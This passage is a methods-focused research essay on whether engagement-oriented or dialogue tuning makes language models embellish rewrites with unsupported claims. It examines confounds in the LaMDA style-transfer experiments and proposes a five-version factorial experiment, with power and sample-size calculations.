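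The same-data control would be easy to apply to El and Zou's experiment, the one that used source texts. They could train another copy of each model on a random version from each pair, with the same amount of training and, for text feedback, the same readers' comments. If that copy added as many new figures as the model trained on the winning versions, the audience's choices would not be the cause.

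## Ruling out other causes and designing a decisive test

A same-data control can rule out damage from tuning in general. But differences in prompts, how the models choose words, output length or training data could also make one model add more details than another. Each would produce a different pattern, so researchers can check for it. Several could have lowered the dialogue-tuned LaMDA's overlap scores.

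### Prompts, scoring and sampling in the LaMDA experiment

The augmented prompt in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* contains seven finished rewrites, several of which embellish their sources. In one source, a doctor smiles and gives Linda a lollipop when he asks her to take her medicine. The "more scary" rewrite makes the doctor a woman, drops the smile and the lollipop, and adds "a malicious gleam" in the doctor's eye that Linda doesn't like. The rewrite about Mohammed's disappointing film is also one of the seven. A model that continues this pattern will add details of its own.

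If the examples are the cause, replacing them with strictly faithful ones should remove most of the additions. Reif and colleagues didn't try this, but their results suggest that the examples don't explain the gap between the two versions of LaMDA. Both versions received the same seven rewrites, so the examples could only create a gap if tuning had made the model imitate them more closely. The gap in reference overlap was also larger without examples (11 points with the zero-shot prompt) than with them (5.7 points with the augmented prompt). GPT-3 had much higher overlap than the untuned LaMDA, despite receiving the same examples.

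The prompt format did differ between the two models. The untuned model received running text in which the words "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more scary" introduced the rewrite. The tuned model received a conversation in which one person made requests such as "Rewrite it to be more scary" and another supplied the rewrites. Reif and colleagues chose this wording because it worked better with the tuned model, but the difference in format could account for some or all of the gap. To find out, researchers would have to test both models with both formats. If format is the cause, overlap will depend on the format and hardly at all on tuning.

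Giving both models the same prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may react to it differently. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) asked three models for long factual answers, then added a request for a particular length and structure. With that request, the hallucination rates of the two instruction-tuned models fell from 83.6% and 72.8% to 12.3% and 14.8%, while the base model's rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.4%. The apparent effect of tuning was therefore modest with one prompt and enormous with the other, so a fair test needs several prompts.

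Scoring probably explains part of the zero-shot gap, because outputs without a rewrite inside curly brackets received a zero. One such output was a comment that a good rewrite might say the dress is pretty, which is usable but in the wrong form. In the human evaluation, which used only the tuned model, 25.4% of zero-shot outputs contained no valid rewrite, compared with 0.6% for the augmented prompt.

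Those outputs were rewrites of story sentences, so the rate of invalid answers may have been different for restaurant reviews. If it was also 25.4%, the tuned model's style accuracy on its valid rewrites was 59.1/0.746, or about 79%, and its overlap was roughly 17.6/0.746, or 23.6. The gap in overlap would then shrink from 11 points to 5. It may shrink by less, because the untuned model sometimes failed in the same way. With the augmented prompt, the correction changes the tuned model's overlap by less than 0.1, so invalid answers can't explain the gap for that prompt unless they were much more common on the reviews.

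Sampling is a better explanation for the gap between LaMDA and GPT-3. Both versions of LaMDA chose each word from the 40 most probable, a method called top-k sampling. GPT-3 used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which means it chose from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 60%. Suppose a model gives a probability of 65% to the word that copies the source. Nucleus sampling will always choose that word, while top-k sampling will choose another about a third of the time. Top-k sampling would copy ten such words in a row only about 1% of the time. This may be a large part of why GPT-3's overlap was so much higher than the untuned LaMDA's.

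Sampling can also affect how much a model invents. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that choosing less risky words during sampling reduced the share of claims that had no support on the web by 35% to 74%, while the outputs stayed the same length and made about as many claims.

Both versions of LaMDA used the same sampling rule, so that rule can't explain the gap between them on its own. A difference in how the software chose among finished candidates could explain it. In the standard setup that Thoppilan and colleagues describe, both versions write sixteen candidates. The untuned model returns the one with the best score for probability and length, while the tuned model returns the one it grades highest for being sensible, specific and interesting. Reif and colleagues also generated sixteen candidates for each source, but they don't explain how they chose one for their main results.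 If they used the standard setup, they compared rewrites selected partly for interest with rewrites selected for probability. Taking one candidate at random from each model would remove this problem.

### The request itself

Some instructions make a model likely to invent detail. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, had one language model edit prompts about a source text until another model answered them badly. The most common edits cut material from the source or removed warnings against unsupported claims, and others asked for detail that the source didn't contain. The average severity of unsupported additions rose from 25 to 82 on a scale from 0 to 100.

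However, the request did not always cause the unsupported claims. A set of 219 edited prompts passed checks that they could be answered from the source and asked for nothing beyond it, yet the model still made unsupported claims in 89 of its responses to them (41%). The procedure edited each prompt over several rounds and kept only the worst response, so this figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

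If the request causes the additions, they should be common when someone asks for a more descriptive text and rare when someone asks for a paraphrase, regardless of how the model was trained. The two versions of LaMDA received the same requests for a change of sentiment, so the requests could have caused a difference in additions only if the tuned model interpreted them more freely. Asking for a change of formality is a stricter test because it gives a model no reason to add anything.

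### Length

A model makes more errors in longer texts even when its training hasn't changed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. If the longer biographies contained five times as many facts, they contained more than eight times as many false facts.

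Zhao and colleagues tested whether early mistakes led to later ones by putting false information in the first sentence of some biographies. The remaining sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% compared with 90.8%). They concluded that the model first used the facts it had learned best, then moved on to less certain ones. A rewrite has even fewer facts available, because it may use only those in the source.

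If length is the cause, models should make equally many additions when their rewrites are equally long. Researchers can test this by requesting a fixed length or by comparing only rewrites of similar length. Comparing only similar-length rewrites can hide a real effect, though. If engagement training teaches a model to add anecdotes, the anecdotes will make its rewrites longer, and leaving out the long rewrites will remove much of the evidence. It is therefore best to report the difference both with and without an adjustment for length.

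Length could explain the gap between the two versions of LaMDA, but the published lengths are all for the tuned version.

### Background knowledge and weaker use of the source

A tuned model may also add facts it learned in pretraining. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families by putting a short false statement in the prompt. The tuned models were more likely to reject the statement and answer from memory. That is usually what someone asking a question wants, but a rewrite should keep the source's claims.

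Outside facts seem to be a minority of the errors in summaries. Of 100 hallucinated statements that *HALoGEN* (2025) examined in summaries by capable models, 83 came from misreading the source and 17 introduced an outside fact. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), 22 of 120 plain-language summaries contained hallucinated content. The researchers counted correct outside information separately from incorrect information and from findings that the model had reversed. It would be useful to count these separately in rewrites too.

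If the additions come from background knowledge, most of them should be true, and they should be more common for well-known subjects. Researchers can test this with sources about invented people and places, such as the Mill Street bakery. A model might still add from general knowledge that bakers start work early, but if it adds that this bakery won a prize in 1998, it made that up. Background knowledge is unlikely to explain the LaMDA gap, because the model probably knew little about the restaurants in the reviews.

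Tuning may also lead to added detail by weakening the model's use of the source. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* examined three tuning datasets and found that few responses depended on text supplied by the user. When the researchers marked the few that did, models trained on them became better at tasks that require such text. If this is the cause, rewrites should also omit and contradict more of the source, whereas engagement training should mainly increase additions.

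### Dialogue data that already contain unsupported claims

A model can also learn to add unsupported claims by imitating people who make them. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, looked for such claims in three collections of conversations widely used for training: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. In each, people chat about a topic with a short text about it in front of them. Two linguists checked 200 responses from each collection against these texts. They then did the same for responses by three models trained on the collections. The table gives the percentage of responses that were wholly or partly hallucinated:

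| Responses written by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people it learned from. With 200 responses on each side, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the increase is hard to attribute to chance. DoHA, which processes the source text separately from the conversation, had a clear increase only on TopicalChat. CTRL's training steered it toward objective responses supported by the source. On Wizard of Wikipedia it hallucinated much less than people did, but 42% of its responses were faithful and unhelpful, often because it copied the source text without regard to the conversation.

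These percentages would be misleading as estimates of false statements because Dziri and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if the text didn't support it, even if it was true. They also included opinions and feelings, and these personal remarks made up 51% to 62% of the hallucinations in the human responses. Telling a chat partner "I love green" doesn't misinform them, but a model that learns to make such remarks may be more likely to add one to a rewrite.

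Other counts for Wizard of Wikipedia are similar or worse. Crowdworkers who checked 4,000 responses for Dziri and colleagues judged that 74.4% were hallucinated. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021), a classifier labeled only 23% of the training responses as following from the source.

These models were trained to predict what people had written, not rewarded for being engaging. Those people had little reason to keep to the text. Some ignored it, some used their own knowledge and some pretended to be someone else. A reward for engagement, by contrast, can teach a model to embellish even if every human example it has seen is faithful. If unfaithful examples are the cause, correcting them should reduce the additions even when the conversations remain lively.

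For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers edited 21,447 responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, or 84.7% of those sampled, to remove unsupported claims. In one original conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether their partner surfs, and the partner claims to love it. In the edited version, the partner says it is a bot and can't surf, then passes on a fact about surfing from the source text. After editing, raters judged only 5.6% of a sample of responses to be hallucinated.

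The researchers trained one T5 model on the original conversations and another on the edited ones, and people judged the responses. The hallucination rate was 55.8% with the original data and 23.2% with the edited data. Average engagingness rose from 1.72 to 2.33 on a scale of 1 to 4. So a model can learn to be more engaging in conversation while inventing less. However, raters scored engagingness only for responses they had already judged faithful, so the two averages don't cover comparable sets of responses.

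The results on engagingness were also mixed on other collections. The model trained on edited conversations scored higher than a T5 model trained on each collection's own data on CMU-DoG (2.14 against 1.57) but lower on TopicalChat (2.20 against 2.56). It hallucinated less than the T5 model on both.

Bad data can't be the whole cause of hallucination in these models, because T5 still hallucinated in 23.2% of its responses after training on data in which 5.6% of responses were hallucinated. All of these results concern replies in conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about rewriting.

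Bad data could well have contributed to the LaMDA gap. The turns that Google used for dialogue tuning came from public forums, where people usually write from experience rather than from a text in front of them.

### Which causes could explain the LaMDA results

The causes differ in whether they could explain the gap between the two versions of LaMDA or the gap between LaMDA and GPT-3:

| Possible cause | Gap between the two LaMDA versions | Gap between untuned LaMDA and GPT-3 |
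|---|---|---|
| Embellished examples in the prompt | Only if tuning made LaMDA imitate them more | Only if LaMDA imitated them more |
| Prompt format | Yes | No, the format was the same |
| Invalid answers scored as zero | Partly, with the zero-shot prompt | Unknown, but probably little |
| Sampling rule | No, the rule was the same | Yes |
| Different selection among candidates | Yes, if the standard setup was in use | Yes |
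| The request | Only if tuning made LaMDA interpret it more freely | Only if LaMDA interpreted it more freely |
| Longer rewrites | Yes | Yes |
| Background knowledge | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Unsupported claims in dialogue data | Yes | Possibly, since half of LaMDA's pretraining data was dialogue |

Prompt format is the most serious of these possible causes for the two LaMDA versions, because their prompts certainly differed in format and nobody measured the effect. It would also have been the easiest to rule out, by running the existing models again with the prompts swapped.

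### Five versions of one model

A new experiment could avoid most of these problems by training five versions of the same base model. Each training example would start from a short passage. In the conversational examples, someone chats about the passage. In the plain ones, someone asks for an explanation of it in ordinary prose. Another model would write eight responses of similar length to each request, and the researchers would choose one for the base model to imitate:

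| Version | Training examples | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-neutral | Plain | One at random |
| Plain-engaging | Plain | The one that raters find most engaging |
| Chat-neutral | Conversational | One at random |
| Chat-engaging | Conversational | The one that raters find most engaging |
| Chat-faithful | Conversational | The one best supported by the passage |

The first four versions combine each kind of training example with each way of choosing a response. This factorial design separates the effect of conversation from the effect of engagement, whereas Google's tuning of LaMDA combined the two. The neutral versions are same-data controls, like the one in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

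All five versions would use the same prompt format in training and testing. The test prompts would contain only faithful examples and ask for a change of formality. Each version would rewrite each source once, with the same sampling rule and no selection among candidates. Half the sources would be about invented subjects. Readers who didn't know which version produced a rewrite would check its claims against the source.

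The main comparison would use only sources that both versions rewrote in the requested style, so that their style accuracy was equal. These may be the easier sources, so the researchers should also report the result for all valid rewrites. A separate test could ask for a "more engaging" rewrite, with rules set in advance for which additions that request permits.

Choosing among finished responses is only one form of engagement training. Researchers could run the same design with reinforcement learning, as long as the neutral versions received the same amount of training.

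### How many rewrites are needed

The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the true rates. Suppose that 10% of the chat-neutral version's rewrites contain an unsupported addition and that engagement training raises this to 15%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the increase (80% power), and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. A standard approximation for the number of rewrites per version is

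n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

That makes about 3,400 rewrites for the five versions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation.

The number of rewrites needed depends heavily on the rates. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 rewrites per version, so it is worth running a small pilot first to estimate the rates. Missed additions also increase the number needed. If readers caught only 60% of the rewrites that had an addition, a rise from 10% to 15% would look like a rise from 6% to 9%, and detecting it would take about 1,200 rewrites per version.

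The calculation assumes independent rewrites, but ten rewrites of the same source are not independent, because a source that leads to additions once will probably do so again. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures the resulting loss of information, where m is the number of rewrites per source and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten rewrites per source and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 680 rewrites would be worth only about 184 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 with 13 repetitions of each programming task. Using 680 different sources is therefore much better.

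The five versions should all rewrite the same 680 sources. Researchers can then compare two versions source by source, which removes some of the variation between easy and difficult texts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the sample-size formula for paired comparisons. If two versions' results had a correlation of 0.3 across sources, about 480 sources would be enough. It would be risky to rely on the smaller number, because when Lee and colleagues gave the same prompts to five models, the correlations between the models' severity scores were only 0.04 to 0.19. Scores from versions of one base model would probably correlate more strongly, but researchers would need a pilot to confirm this.

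If both versions produce a rewrite in the requested style for only 85% of sources, the researchers need about 800 sources to have 680 left. Making several comparisons also increases the chance of a false alarm. Under Holm's procedure, which *evalci* applies, the strongest of four results must reach a significance level of 1.25% instead of 5%. Planning for that level raises the number of usable sources needed from 680 to about 970.

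Averaging over both kinds of training example reduces the number. The average effect of engagement is

½ × [ (chat-engaging − chat-neutral) + (plain-engaging − plain-neutral) ]

where each name stands for that version's rate of rewrites with an unsupported addition. If engagement raises the rate from 10% to 15% with both kinds of example, about 340 rewrites per version are enough to detect this average. But if the rate rises only for the chat-engaging version, the researchers need the difference between the two brackets, and detecting that takes about 1,250 per version. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes mixed-effects models that can analyse all the versions together while allowing for items that share a passage.

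The researchers should also train several copies of each version and check that the difference between versions is larger than the differences between copies of the same version, because more rewrites can't make up for training each version only once.

### What each result would mean

These illustrative results show how the four factorial versions would separate the main explanations. The figures are percentages of rewrites with at least one unsupported addition:

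| Explanation | Plain-neutral | Plain-engaging | Chat-neutral | Chat-engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing engaging responses causes additions | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Conversational examples cause additions | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the combination causes additions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| The request, prompt, sampling or base model causes additions | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

To test the last explanation, the researchers would change the prompt or the sampling rule and see whether the rate changed by about the same amount in every version.

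The chat-faithful version helps test the second explanation, that the conversational form alone causes additions. If that is right, this version should make about as many additions as the chat-neutral one. If it makes far fewer, developers can keep the conversational training and prevent the additions by choosing better responses.

A higher rate in the engaging versions would still need explaining, because raters may have chosen responses that were longer or that contained unsupported claims. Further checks can distinguish these possibilities:

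| Possible reason for the higher rate | Expected result of the check |
|---|---|
| Longer rewrites | The difference disappears when all versions must write the same length |
| Unsupported claims in the chosen responses | The difference disappears after editors remove those claims and the researchers train the version again |
| Background knowledge | The additions are mostly true and are rare for invented subjects |
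| Weaker use of the source | Omissions and contradictions increase as much as additions |
| Learning a livelier style | The difference remains after all of these checks |

The check on the chosen responses matters most for developers. If editing those responses eliminates the difference, developers can train a model to be engaging as long as they remove unsupported claims from its examples. If the difference remains, a model can learn to embellish from lively but faithful text, and developers would have to check its rewrites as well as its training data.

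Finding no difference would also be informative, within limits. If two versions each had additions in 10% of 680 rewrites, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.2 to +3.2 percentage points. That interval would rule out the 5-point increase in the example but not a 2-point increase, which could still matter in a product that rewrites millions of texts.
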